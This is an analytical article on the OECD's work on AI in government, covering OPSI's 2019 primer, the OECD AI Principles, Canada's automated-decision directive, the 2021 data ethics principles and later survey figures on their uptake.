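# The OECD Observatory of Public Sector Innovation and the OECD's other work on AI in government

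## The OECD bodies involved and the AI Principles they share

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries and headquarters in Paris. It compares national policies and drafts common standards. Since 2019 several of its teams have advised governments on using artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work, such as in chatbots that answer tax questions or software that helps officials decide who receives a benefit. The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), a team that studies and supports new ways of working in government, published a primer on AI for public servants in 2019. The OECD's digital government team published principles on data ethics in 2021. The OECD also published reports titled "Governing with Artificial Intelligence" in 2024 and 2025, and a survey of governments in 2026.

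A different part of the organisation drew up the OECD AI Principles of 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and runs OECD.AI, an online observatory of AI policy. Both parts use the same Principles but report to different committees.

### How the OECD produces a standard

The OECD Secretariat has more than 3,500 employees, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure* page, and is divided into directorates for subjects such as tax, education and public governance. Its staff do the drafting, while more than 300 committees and other specialist bodies plan and review what they write and decide whether to release it. The Council is above these committees and has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union, with ministers attending once a year.

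The Council can adopt two main kinds of text: Decisions, which legally bind members, and Recommendations, which do not. The OECD still describes Recommendations as a political commitment and expects each Adherent, meaning a country or body that has formally signed up, to do its best to carry them out. The responsible committee usually reports to the Council every few years on Adherents' progress. Declarations are looser still. The OECD (2019) explained when it consulted the public on one that individual governments adopt a Declaration together, rather than the Council adopting it.

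### Two lines of responsibility

| | Government's own use of technology | AI policy in general |
|---|---|---|
| Directorate | Public Governance (GOV) | Science, Technology and Innovation |
| Teams | OPSI; Digital Government and Data Unit | OECD.AI team |
| Committee | Public Governance Committee | Digital Policy Committee |
| Officials' groups | National Contact Points (for OPSI); E-Leaders (for digital government) | Working Party on AI Governance |
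| Main Recommendation | Digital Government Strategies, 2014 | Artificial Intelligence, 2019 |

OPSI dates from 2011, and AI is only one of its subjects. According to the OECD's website, its job is to spot new practices in government, study how they become routine, and advise officials who want to try them. A network of National Contact Points, with officials from 33 member and 7 non-member countries, helps the Public Governance Committee steer OPSI's work.

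The Digital Government and Data Unit, which OPSI calls its sister team, has a more formal status. It works with the OECD Working Party of Senior Digital Government Officials (E-Leaders), which reports to the same committee. In 2012 the E-Leaders' predecessor network set up a task force of 13 countries to draft what became the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Government Strategies* (2014). The Recommendation is that governments plan their use of technology and data as a whole. It covers openness and public engagement, co-ordination between ministries, and the skills, business processes and legal frameworks needed to carry out the plans. To track progress, the Secretariat built the Digital Government Index, a survey-based score of how mature each central government's digital policies are.

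When the OECD (2024) reviewed that Recommendation, it counted the data ethics principles among the standards that reinforce it. It also named two later legal instruments as complementary, one on data sharing and one on digital identity. It did not list the AI Recommendation with them, although the Digital Policy Committee had received a draft for comment.

The AI Principles came from the Digital Policy Committee, then called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which agreed in May 2018 to form a group of experts. The group, more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee wrote a draft from the group's work, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft in March. The Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. In 2022 the committee created its Working Party on AI Governance.

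In the same text, the Council instructed the committee to provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy, and the OECD launched the OECD.AI observatory for that purpose in February 2020. Its core is a database of national AI strategies and policies, which government contact points update. According to the OECD's vacancy notice *Technical Analyst* (2023), the observatory's staff belonged to the Digital Economy Policy Division of the Science, Technology and Innovation Directorate. OECD.AI has since joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that Canada and France founded in 2020, and the OECD now presents their combined work under the partnership's name.

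### What the AI Principles contain

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has two parts. The first sets out five principles for everyone involved with AI. In their current wording they come to this:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, reduce inequalities and protect the environment.
- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** Those who build or run AI should respect these throughout a system's life and put safeguards in place, such as human oversight.
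- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should have the information they need to challenge its output.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
- **Accountability.** Those who build or run a system answer for its functioning, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks continuously.

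The second part makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research; foster an ecosystem of data, computing power and other infrastructure; set policies that allow trustworthy AI to move from research into use; build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market; and co-operate internationally. The OECD often calls all ten items the "AI Principles".

The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system, partly to clarify that the term includes systems that generate content. In May 2024 it added text on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, along with the provision on overriding or retiring a system that causes harm. It also moved traceability and risk management under accountability.

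One of the 2024 changes matters a good deal for administrative decisions. The 2019 wording called for plain information about a system's factors and logic so that people adversely affected by an output could challenge it. The new wording calls for such information so that anyone affected can understand the output, but only "where feasible and useful".

### Governments as users of AI

The Recommendation covers public bodies because it counts as an "AI actor" any person or organisation that takes an active part in building, deploying or running an AI system, and makes no exception for the state. A tax authority that runs a chatbot is an AI actor, and so is a ministry that buys a system from a supplier and uses it. The Council calls on all AI actors to apply the five principles according to their roles. It also asks governments, as Adherents, to promote and implement the principles.

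This coverage is complete but very general. The same provisions apply to a shop that recommends products and to an agency that refuses someone a benefit, although the person refused cannot go to another provider. The Recommendation has no provisions specifically on public procurement or administrative decisions, and many of its duties depend on what is appropriate to the context.

The second part describes governments almost entirely as policymakers who fund, regulate, train and negotiate. The operative text never uses the phrase "public sector" and mentions public services only once, in the recommendation on the labour market, under which governments should promote the responsible use of AI at work to improve, among other things, "the quality of jobs and of public services". The words "and of public services" were added in the 2024 revision, and the OECD's own summary of the changes omits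 them. The text therefore gives a minister principles to respect in a department's AI projects, but very little guidance on how to run them.

### What the 2024 report found about the public sector

The Council had told the Digital Policy Committee to report on implementation within five years. In that report, the OECD (2024) counted 46 Adherents (the 38 OECD members and eight others) and described a database of 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It concluded that Adherents were making progress on all ten Principles.

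Government use of AI has no chapter of its own in the report, but examples turn up under several headings:

- Dutch public authorities must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use algorithms.
- Canadian federal institutions must publish an impact assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions.
- Helsinki and Amsterdam keep public registers of the algorithms they use.
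- The United Kingdom has had a standard since 2022 for what public bodies should disclose about theirs.
- France, Portugal, Norway and the United Kingdom have issued guidance on AI in public administration.

These measures fit the Principles well enough, but it is much less clear whether the Principles brought them about. One of the report's examples, a French law on the transparency of government algorithms, dates from 2016, three years before the Principles existed. The OECD gives no account of a link for most of the others. The best evidence of direct influence on public administration is a single sentence stating that Denmark and Ireland incorporated the Principles into their public-sector guidelines. The method also favours positive findings, since governments report their own initiatives to the database and the committee responsible for the Recommendation then assesses its success.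 A questionnaire to national delegates supplemented the database, but only seventeen answered its question on the opportunities of advanced AI.

In the questionnaire, some Adherents said that the Principles were hard to turn into practical measures because they are so broad. Limited technical knowledge and money made this harder. They asked the OECD for detailed guidelines, case studies, training and advice for particular sectors.

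GOV already had some guidance of that kind, for at least one sector. Yet the report's table of OECD guidance on the five recommendations to governments includes nothing from GOV. It lists joint projects with the directorates for employment and education, the science policy committee and the International Energy Agency. The table is headed "Select projects", so the omission does not prove that anyone judged GOV's work irrelevant. But OPSI's primer and the data ethics principles are also missing from the report's references. The Secretariat did use GOV's statistics, such as the finding from the 2023 Digital Government Index that only 59% of OECD countries had a data strategy for the public sector.

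### How OPSI describes the relation

On the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* page, OPSI writes that its work "feeds into broader OECD efforts on Artificial Intelligence". OPSI names OECD.AI as the organisational lead, including for the adoption of the AI Principles.

Formally, the Recommendation gives the job of writing practical guidance to the Digital Policy Committee, through its working party. Other committees have a right to be consulted on the periodic report to the Council but have no other task. GOV advises governments on AI under the authority of the Public Governance Committee.

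The OECD is building an OECD.AI Index to monitor how countries implement the AI Recommendation. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), two items in the OECD.AI Index come from GOV's survey on digital government. One covers a country's strategic approach to cloud infrastructure, and the other covers whether the central government uses AI in internal processes, public services and policymaking. This contribution is modest, but it brings governments' own use of AI into the measurement of the Principles. OECD.AI also lists "AI in Government" among its priority issues and describes governments as developers and users of AI as well as regulators.

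On 22 May 2019, the day the Council adopted the AI Recommendation, ministers from 40 countries adopted a Declaration on Public Sector Innovation, as OPSI announced in the OECD's *It’s official* (2019). OPSI had developed the Declaration with its National Contact Points. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation that covered the ministerial meeting, reported that ministers noted both texts in their joint statement. The shared meeting is the only connection these sources show between the two. The Declaration's five principles, which include equipping public servants to innovate and testing new ideas, concern innovation in general, and none of them mentions AI.

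### Where OPSI sits now

GOV has reorganised its teams, which makes it harder to tell who wrote its documents. In an undated report by Monteiro, Lopes and Parazzoli, OPSI is a unit of the Innovative, Digital and Open Government Division (INDIGO), and Marco Daglio heads the unit. By the time of the 2025 report on governing with AI, which INDIGO co-ordinated, the OECD listed Daglio as acting head of the Digital Government Unit, a shorter name for OPSI's sister team. INDIGO still existed in February 2026, when it produced that year's paper on the Digital Government Index.

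By June it was no longer credited. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) came from the Government Performance and Indicators Division, while open government had moved to a division that also handles anti-corruption and integrity. Under a slightly different name, the Governance Indicators and Performance Division, the indicators division had already prepared the OECD's *Government at a Glance 2025* (2025), a statistical comparison of public administrations.

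OPSI's place in this arrangement is uncertain. Its website lists it under GOV but gives no further detail, and the Outlook's acknowledgements do not mention it. The best clue is the OECD's *Head of Division, Governance Indicators and Performance* (2026), a June 2026 job advertisement for the next head of the indicators division, which lists public sector innovation, digital government and AI among the duties. OPSI's subject has therefore probably moved to that division together with digital government. These documents do not show whether OPSI survives there as a separate unit or only as a name and a website.

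## OPSI's 2019 primer and its survey of national AI strategies

OPSI did its main work on AI well before these reorganisations. In November 2019 it published *Hello, World* (Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, 2019), a long introduction to AI for public servants, named after the first program people traditionally write when learning to code. Its four chapters cover definitions of AI, how machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) works, government practice, and advice to officials.

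The primer took ten months of research, according to the OECD blog post *Report Launch*. A seven-week public consultation brought in about 1,500 comments from more than 75 people and organisations. Two of the four authors, Jamie Berryhill and Kévin Kok Heang, worked at OPSI. The other two were Rob Clogher, who was studying for a master's degree in public administration, and Keegan McBride, who managed a laboratory for AI in government at Tallinn University of Technology. OPSI worked with the E-Leaders and its National Contact Points. The reviewers included Barbara Ubaldi from the OECD's digital government team and Karine Perset and Luis Aranda from its AI policy team. OPSI issued the primer as a working paper, without the note of approval by the Public Governance Committee that its later reports on the subject carry.

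The technical chapters are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019 Berryhill and colleagues could write that all AI was "narrow", meaning that each system handled a specific kind of task, such as recognising speech or classifying images. They described AI with general human abilities as science fiction. That account is now out of date, because general-purpose models can write, program, interpret images and prove new mathematical theorems.

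### Whether to use AI at all

Berryhill and colleagues advise officials to find out what the users of a service need, define the problem, and only then compare AI with the alternatives. Officials who are keen on a new technology often pick it first and then look for a problem it could solve. Berryhill and colleagues think AI may be the wrong choice for many problems, perhaps most. One of their examples is Accurx, a British start-up that set out to improve antibiotic prescriptions with machine learning but found a more effective business in text messages that helped more patients turn up to their appointments.

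The primer also says that AI is likely to predict better than people when the task is routine, the outcome depends on many interacting factors, and there is plenty of stable data that represent the people concerned. It adds three questions from the government of New South Wales in Australia: whether the technology can do the job, whether automation would benefit the community as well as the agency, and whether the proposal would be unworkable without AI.

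This is probably the most durable part of the primer, though one of its tests has aged. The primer reproduces British guidance that officials should check that they have enough data for the AI to learn from, but an agency that uses a supplier's ready-trained model may need no training data of its own.

### The six groups of advice

For governments that do go ahead, the advice falls into six groups:

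- Leaders should set a clear direction and leave room for experiments. One method is a "sandbox", a protected setting in which an agency can test a system, sometimes under relaxed rules. The authors warn that a case for AI based on job cuts would win little support from staff.
- Project teams should mix professions and backgrounds. Lawyers, policy analysts and front-line staff should work with the developers from the start, partly because a uniform team is more likely to miss biases in its own system.
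- Governments should take a trustworthy, fair and accountable approach. This means legal and ethical rules at the design stage, a defined role for the humans involved, explanations of decisions and checks for bias. The authors cite risk-assessment software in Broward County, Florida, which often overestimated the risk that black defendants would reoffend and underestimated it for white defendants.
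- Agencies need good data and must collect and use them ethically. European Union law, for instance, restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes.
- Governments need money, skills, suppliers and computing infrastructure. Contracts should let them inspect a supplier's source code for audits, even if the supplier keeps the code from the public.
- They should prepare for large changes in what AI can do, by reviewing strategies regularly and avoiding long contracts that tie them to one proprietary system.

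Some of this advice conflicts. Strict controls slow down experiments, but Berryhill and colleagues point out that delay can also do harm, since existing procedures probably contain error and bias. They leave each government to find its own balance. They also concede that the number of considerations may seem overwhelming, and offer examples from other countries to help. But many of these examples were only plans at the time. The sandboxes for public-sector AI in Estonia, Lithuania and Finland were all proposals in recent national strategies, so they could not yet show whether the method worked.

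### The small role of the AI Principles

Berryhill and colleagues take their working definition of AI from the OECD's Recommendation. They print the Recommendation's five principles in a box in their chapter of advice, as an example of international standards that save each government from working alone. The box is in the part on leadership and direction. The part on trustworthy AI never names the principles, though a reader might expect to find them applied there.

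The primer relies there on more practical sources. One is a set of rules from Etalab, the French government's open data team, under which an agency should tell people when it uses an algorithm, explain individual results and provide a way to appeal. Another is the ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, which include a trial checklist for developers. It covers, for example, whether they have a procedure for stopping the system safely and whether outsiders can report risks or biases.

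One reason for this choice is that the primer treats ethical principles as necessary but insufficient, because they affect behaviour only when institutions build them into their procedures. Timing may also have mattered, since ten months of research implies a start around January 2019, before the Council had adopted the Principles. The framework that closes the chapter asks each government to define principles for its own use of AI, such as fairness, transparency and privacy, but does not tell it to apply the OECD's five.

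### From principle to rule in Canada

The primer's best example of principles built into procedure is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Canadian government had tested algorithms that helped sort temporary visa applications from China and India, and it wanted common safeguards in place before other departments adopted similar tools. It published the Directive on 1 April 2019, to take effect across the federal government a year later. The Directive was published seven weeks before the Council adopted the AI Principles, so it cannot be an application of them, but the two texts address many of the same issues.

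Before a department uses software to decide who qualifies for a benefit, for example, its leaders must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. They answer questions about whether the applicants are especially vulnerable, whether a decision's effects are reversible, whether the algorithm will be hard to explain, and who collected its training data. The answers produce a rating from 1, for brief and reversible effects, to 4, for significant and irreversible ones. The rating sets the department's minimum obligations.

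| What the AI Principles call for | What the Canadian rules add |
|---|---|
| People can understand and challenge AI-based outcomes | Public notice and explanations that depend on the rating; ways to appeal |
| Human intervention "where necessary" | A degree of human involvement that depends on the rating |
| Continual assessment of risks | Tests of the system and monitoring for bias and other unexpected results |
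| Accountability for proper functioning | An assessment that leaders complete and publish; approval before operation |

The words "where necessary" in the AI Principles let the organisation that runs a system decide for itself when a human should step in. In Canada, a standard set of questions largely settles the matter, and the answers are published. The department still assesses its own system, which is a weakness, so publication is an important check. Canadian officials stressed its value to the authors. The Directive at first covered only systems that make or support decisions about the public.

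Berryhill and colleagues report that departments had started to change their behaviour before the Directive took full effect, and that Germany and Mexico had moved to adopt modified versions of the questionnaire. This evidence is early and draws heavily on interviews with Canadian officials. The primer includes no count of completed assessments and no example of a system that a department changed or abandoned as a result.

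### Counting national strategies

For the primer, OPSI also surveyed the world's national AI strategies. By 15 November 2019 it had found 50 countries, counting the European Union as one, that had a strategy or were preparing one. Of these, 36 had or planned either a separate strategy for AI in the public sector or a dedicated part of a broader one. Four others discussed government mainly as a supporter of the wider economy. OPSI could not tell whether several of the unfinished strategies would cover the public sector.

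OPSI compiled the figures from the strategies themselves, from public statements about forthcoming strategies, and from an earlier OECD paper on emerging technologies by Ubaldi and colleagues. It published the details for each country on a web page that it updated periodically. The public-sector parts of the strategies commonly covered topics such as automation of routine work, better use of government data, ethical guidance and training for civil servants.

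The count is good evidence that, by late 2019, governments with an AI strategy usually meant to use the technology themselves. It is very little evidence of how far they had got. Finland planned to invest EUR 100 million between 2020 and 2023 to launch 10 to 20 AI-based public services, yet it counts the same as a government that had only announced that its future strategy would include the public sector. The count also doesn't show whether a strategy had a budget, whether anyone carried it out, or whether agencies without a strategy were already using AI.

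The OECD has since asked more detailed questions. The questionnaire for its AI policy toolkit lets governments mark each element of policy as planned, in progress or implemented (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, the AI component of the Digital Government Index covers oversight bodies, transparency and actual use as well as strategies.

### A closer look at Latin America and the Caribbean

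The OECD and CAF, a development bank for Latin America, published *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* in March 2022, after the Public Governance Committee had approved it in January. The study covers 17 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean and shows how much a count of AI strategies can leave out.

Berryhill drafted the report with Ricardo Zapata, a consultant on digital government. According to the acknowledgements, four analysts from OPSI's sister team, the Digital Government and Data Unit, contributed, and AI policy staff from OECD.AI commented. The report team reviewed national strategies and commitments, interviewed officials, and held virtual missions, including detailed ones with Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay.

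Seven of the countries had a national AI strategy or were developing one, and all seven strategies addressed the public sector, which would have been a perfect score by OPSI's 2019 method. The OECD found that all of them specified actions and objectives and most had measurable goals, but most lacked time frames, funding mechanisms and ways to monitor progress.

The report gives the AI Principles a much larger role than the primer did. It records which countries had adhered to them and which had principles of their own, and an annex sorts national laws, guidelines and other instruments under each of the five OECD principles. The annex compares content, so a match does not show that the Principles had any influence, as with the national measures in the OECD's 2024 report.

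Adherence was also a poor guide to performance. Seven countries had adhered to the Principles and seven had strategies, but the two groups were not identical. Costa Rica had adhered without a strategy, and Uruguay had a strategy but had not adhered. Yet the OECD named Uruguay and Colombia as the region's leaders in the capacities that governments need for AI. This suggests that formal support for the Principles and practical readiness are separate matters, though the evidence from so few countries is weak.

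The primer's influence is easier to trace in this report, at least within the OECD. The report assesses each country's capacity for experiments, mixed teams, funding, internal skills, outside expertise and infrastructure, and its ability to judge whether AI suits a problem. These closely match the headings of the primer's advice, which OPSI and its sister team in effect used as a checklist. The report was meant to establish a baseline, so it cannot show whether governments improved afterwards.

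### Algorithmic accountability in 2023

OPSI returned to the subject in the OECD's *Global Trends in Government Innovation 2023* (2023), part of its regular review of new government practices. OPSI analysed 1,084 initiatives from 94 countries and identified four trends. The first, new forms of accountability, included "algorithmic accountability", meaning efforts to make public bodies answerable for the algorithms they use. The Public Governance Committee approved the report in April 2023, after the National Contact Points had reviewed it.

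OPSI found that governments were adopting AI in policies and services while trying to prevent bias and teach public servants about data ethics. The OECD's chapter on the trend, *New forms of accountability for a new era of government*, reports that several governments and outside organisations were promoting transparency and explanations of algorithms. A case study on algorithmic transparency accompanies the chapter. Since 2019, the emphasis had shifted from plans for AI towards controls on systems in use.

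OPSI looks for promising innovations, and its case library accepts submissions from public servants. The collection can therefore reveal a new practice early, but it cannot show how common the practice is and is likely to miss agencies that use algorithms without any such controls.

### What moved to OECD.AI

In the primer, OPSI said it would eventually integrate its web page on national AI strategies with the collection that OECD.AI was preparing. The OECD.AI database, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), took over the purpose of OPSI's page, and the OECD now tracks strategies mainly through its AI policy work. It is unclear whether OECD.AI imported OPSI's entries or collected its own. By April 2021 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy had also cleared a separate study, *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021).

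OECD.AI also republished the primer's launch announcement, *Report Launch* by Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, noting that it was gathering the OECD's AI-related blog posts in one place.

Berryhill, OPSI's innovation lead, later left to become an AI policy analyst at OECD.AI. His staff profile there, *Jamie Berryhill*, lists projects on generative AI, the future of AI and improvements to the database of national strategies and policies. In January 2024 he asked users how OECD.AI should redesign the database.

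## The Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector

While OPSI was writing its primer, the Digital Government and Data Unit was working with a group of governments on the narrower subject of how officials handle data. This work led to the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Data Ethics in the Public Sector*, published in 2021. The document defines data ethics as shared rules of conduct that add to the written law on matters such as privacy. It sets out ten principles, each with a list of actions for public officials. Only one principle deals mainly with AI, but most of the others affect AI projects through the data those projects use.

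### How governments drafted the principles

The project goes back to a meeting of the E-Leaders in Tokyo in 2015, which called for governments to make more use of data without losing public trust. In 2018 one of their working groups, on ownership of personal data, became the Thematic Group on Data-driven Public Sector, led by the Netherlands. Its members mainly exchanged experience at first, but they agreed to write common guidelines on ethics after the E-Leaders met in Seoul that October.

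They showed a first version to the OECD's open data experts in June 2019, about two weeks after the Council had adopted the AI Principles, and to the E-Leaders in September. The two texts were therefore developed at about the same time in different parts of the organisation. The Secretariat also carried out a gap analysis of existing ethical principles on data to see what a new set should cover. The methodology annex does not name those principles or list the gaps, so it is hard to judge how much the new set added.

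Jacob Arturo Rivera Pérez of the Digital Government and Data Unit co-drafted the text and co-ordinated the project. The acknowledgements particularly credit officials from the Dutch interior ministry, the British Government Digital Service and Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat. Jamie Berryhill and Kent Aitken of OPSI commented on the draft, as did the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, and Karine Perset and Luis Aranda of the AI policy team, who had also reviewed OPSI's primer. Contact between the OECD's strands of work on AI seems to have depended on a few people reading one another's drafts.

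The OECD classes the document as a policy paper rather than one of the Council's legal instruments, so countries do not become Adherents to it. Its formal purpose is to help governments carry out a provision of the 2014 Recommendation on Digital Government Strategies.

### The ten principles

The principles fall into four groups according to what they ask of an official. The numbers follow the OECD's order.

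- **Behave properly.** Manage data with integrity (1), and know and follow the government's rules on access, sharing and use (2).
- **Plan projects with care.** Make ethics part of official decision-making (3), be specific about the purpose of using data (5), and set limits on collection, access, sharing and use (6).
- **Keep control.** Monitor the data that go into AI systems and take account of risk before automating decisions (4), and answer for the use of data and deal with risks early (10).
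- **Be open with the public.** Communicate clearly and include those affected (7), publish open data and source code (8), and give individuals and communities more control over their data (9).

The rules on behaviour are similar to those in any civil service code. For example, officials should not use government data for personal profit and should know the penalties for misuse.

The planning principles are harder to satisfy. Officials should first ask whether they need the data at all and, if they do, state the purpose and the legitimate interest behind it. Where a service requires personal data, they should inform the people concerned, or their representatives, and get their approval. Data collected for one purpose may need extra conditions before an agency can use it for another. Agencies should also have rules on when to delete data and, "if feasible", make self-assessments compulsory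 for projects that involve personal data.

The most ambitious demands concern public control. People should be able to opt out of particular uses of their data, including AI training, and to delete their records. Agencies should publish source code for scrutiny, especially when the software processes personal data, as contact-tracing apps do. Officials should also explain the consequences of refusing consent, and the drafters give the example of a slower decision on access to a service. This is in some tension with their statement that people should give or withdraw consent freely, because someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent can hardly choose to wait longer for it.

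Under the principle on risk, agencies should carry out regular and random audits that compare a project's intended outcomes with its actual ones. They should protect whistleblowers and give staff safe ways to report misuse, and they should stop a project if necessary to prevent further harm.

The working group left three subjects for the E-Leaders to explore later: the rights of communities, such as indigenous peoples, over data about them; the environmental effects of data centres; and the abuse of data in election campaigns.

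### Control over AI systems

The fourth principle covers AI systems from their training data to the decisions they support. Officials should check that the data are accurate, suitable and impartial, and record where they came from so that others can examine them. Officials should also have criteria for assessing the risks of AI, including risks from poor training data. The amount of human oversight should match the risk to the person, group or business affected.

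Under the strictest provision, officials should make sure that decisions requiring human insight into someone's circumstances, including decisions on who is eligible for public services, do not "rely solely on automated processes". The official who makes the final decision should get expert help if needed to understand the system's output, and should be open about the data and criteria behind the result.

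Agencies should also have "a timely and formal process" for challenging the use or output of an AI system. Because the process covers use as well as output, a claimant can argue both that the system got her case wrong and that the agency should never have applied it to such cases.

The word "solely", however, makes the principle easy to satisfy. An official who approves every recommendation after a few seconds would meet the literal wording, although the software has in effect made the decision. The Good Practice Principles do not specify how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. They also lack a risk scale like the four levels in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, so each agency must decide how much oversight is enough.

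The principle suits an agency that trains its own system, as does the primer's test of whether an agency has enough training data. An agency that buys access to a general-purpose model can control only what its staff enter into it and what they do with the answers.

### Relation to the AI Principles

The OECD presents the data ethics principles as reinforcing the AI Recommendation, which it lists alongside OECD texts on privacy, public integrity and conflicts of interest without giving it special rank. The drafters borrowed only the Recommendation's definitions of "AI system" and "AI actors". The definition of "AI system" uses the 2019 wording, which the Council has since revised. The drafters did not reproduce the five AI Principles or match their own ten to them. They acknowledged that data ethics and AI ethics overlap, and chose to concentrate on issues specific to data.

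The data ethics principles go further than the OECD's 2019 AI Principles on several points. The AI Principles list privacy and data protection among the values that AI actors should respect, but they do not require an agency to state its purpose before it uses data. They also contain no right to opt out of AI training, no call for agencies to publish their source code and no protection for whistleblowers. The difference in audience probably explains much of this. The AI Principles apply to companies as well as governments, and many companies would have resisted a call to publish their code, whereas a government can instruct its officials to do so. The rule on stating a purpose is older than either text, since the data ethics principles refer to a similar one in the OECD's Privacy Guidelines.

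The OECD AI Principles go further on the AI system itself. They include provisions on securing the system, notifying the people who deal with it, and overriding or retiring it if it is harmful, none of which careful data management alone would achieve.

The AI Recommendation applies to systems because they count as AI, whereas the Good Practice Principles hold that the type of data and the context of its use should determine the rules, whatever the technology. The Principles support collecting as little personal data as possible and note that this could conflict with AI, which needs much larger volumes. They advise looking at the outset for alternatives that use less personal data. The AI Recommendation, by contrast, encourages governments to build up the supply of data for AI while respecting privacy.

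The data ethics principles can themselves conflict in practice, because they call for data to be both representative and minimal. For example, an agency may need to record people's ethnicity to find out whether a model treats an ethnic minority unfairly, even though it would otherwise have no reason to hold such sensitive information. The Good Practice Principles recommend weighing the advantages and disadvantages, but do not say which requirement should take priority.

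### An illustration: flagging doubtful benefit claims

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency wants a model that flags doubtful claims for investigation. It plans to hire a supplier to train the model on several years of old claim files.

| Step | What the data ethics principles require | What the AI Principles add |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A stated purpose, and a check that the agency needs the data | Respect for equality, dignity and other rights |
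| Contract | Rules on data and ethical checks in the supplier's contract | Accountability of the supplier for its own role |
| Training | Checks for bias, a record of the data's origin, minimal collection, a way to opt out | A record of processes and decisions as well as data |
| Use | A human role in decisions on eligibility, with oversight that matches the risk | Notice that AI is involved; a way to override or retire the model |
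| Challenge | A formal process to contest the model's use or output | Plain information on the reasons for a flag, "where feasible and useful" |
| Monitoring | Random audits, protected reporting, a halt if necessary | Continuous management of risks, including security and misuse |

The first difficulty is the training data. Old files show which claims investigators examined and rejected, but investigators may have missed many false claims elsewhere. If they concentrated on certain districts, the model is likely to flag those districts again. Claimants also supplied their information to receive a benefit. Using it to detect fraud is a new purpose, so the agency should consider whether further conditions are necessary.

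If an investigator properly examines a file that the software has flagged, a person still decides. But if the agency suspends payment as soon as the flag appears, the software alone has cut off the claimant's income, at least for a time, even if someone reviews the case some weeks later.

The demands for openness are the hardest to apply. Dishonest claimants have the strongest reason to opt out of having their data used for training, and published source code could help them avoid a flag. The principles make no exception to either demand for fraud detection. The agency could use the primer's compromise, which lets auditors inspect code that the public cannot see, but the principles do not provide for it.

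### Voluntary principles and "data ethics washing"

An agency could endorse all ten principles without changing what it does. The Good Practice Principles acknowledge that publishing non-binding guidelines, or adhering to them, does "not guarantee real-world implementation". The OECD (2021) held a webinar on 7 May 2021 where one question was how governments could put voluntary principles into practice and avoid "data ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical language to make unchanged habits look better.

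The Good Practice Principles propose building ethical checks into decisions that are already binding. A central digital agency that approves projects could make the checks a condition of funding. Procurement officials could write them into contracts, and auditors could examine whether an agency's use of data was proportionate and legitimate. This is a partial solution but a good one, because a project team that needs money has a reason to comply even if it has no interest in ethics.

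Unfortunately, the wording is weakest in the principle on decision-making, which covers funding and procurement. Officials "might consider" making ethics a precondition there, whereas under most of the principles they "should" take the actions listed.

### Uptake in the 2026 figures

The best available evidence on how governments promote ethical data management is in the OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital Government Outlook 2026*. It covers all 38 OECD member countries except Germany and the United States. Of these 36 countries, 30 reported policy initiatives to promote ethical data management. Initiatives in 29 countries addressed managing data with integrity, but only 19 countries had initiatives that addressed ethics in government decision-making, such as procurement rules.

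So eleven of the 30 countries with an initiative had left out the mechanism that the drafters' answer relies on. A sceptic would have predicted roughly this, since a general commitment to integrity is easy to make and a condition on funding or contracts can stop a project. But the other 19 countries had included it, which is more than half of those surveyed and too many to dismiss the answer as mere theory.

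Like OPSI's count of national AI strategies, the figures cover written policies, which agencies may ignore. The OECD chart of the results omits two of the ten principles: the one on clear and inclusive communication and, more importantly, the one on AI training data and automated decisions. The Outlook has separate figures on controls over AI, but these do not measure uptake of the data ethics principles.

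Other results suggest that governments have been better at adopting rules than at checking them. In the Digital Government Index, the average score of OECD countries for the use and governance of data rose from 0.63 in 2023 to 0.74 in 2025, the largest improvement among the index's six dimensions. The monitoring component of that score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. More public bodies had inventories of their data, but governments did less to assess whether the inventories were complete and of good quality. Only 23 of the 36 countries had standards for assessing data quality, although the fourth principle depends on such assessments.

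The OECD reports that adoption has risen since its previous survey, but the rise should not be credited to the 2021 document because that survey is a poor baseline. It covered January 2020 to October 2022, which includes time before and after the document was published (OECD, 2024). It also lacked data for Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland, which the later survey includes.

Governments may often have influenced the principles, too. The drafters based them on practices they had observed in governments, and referred readers to the United Kingdom's existing framework for a definition of data ethics. The British government has since issued a new framework, which *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (Williams, 2026) connects with national plans for AI and digital government. Countries that want guidance also have many other models. An overview by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development,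 lists at least 22 sets of data principles, including those of the African Union and the European Union's data protection law.

The Outlook describes the 30 countries' initiatives as "in line with" the OECD's principles, but its discussion of data ethics names no government that changed its policy because of them. The principles had a much clearer influence on the OECD's own survey, whose answer options closely follow the document's headings. These options may encourage a government to fill a gap before the next round, but they also mean that any national policy on data ethics, whatever its origin, will appear in the results as uptake of the principles.

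## The "Governing with Artificial Intelligence" reports and the 2026 survey of governments

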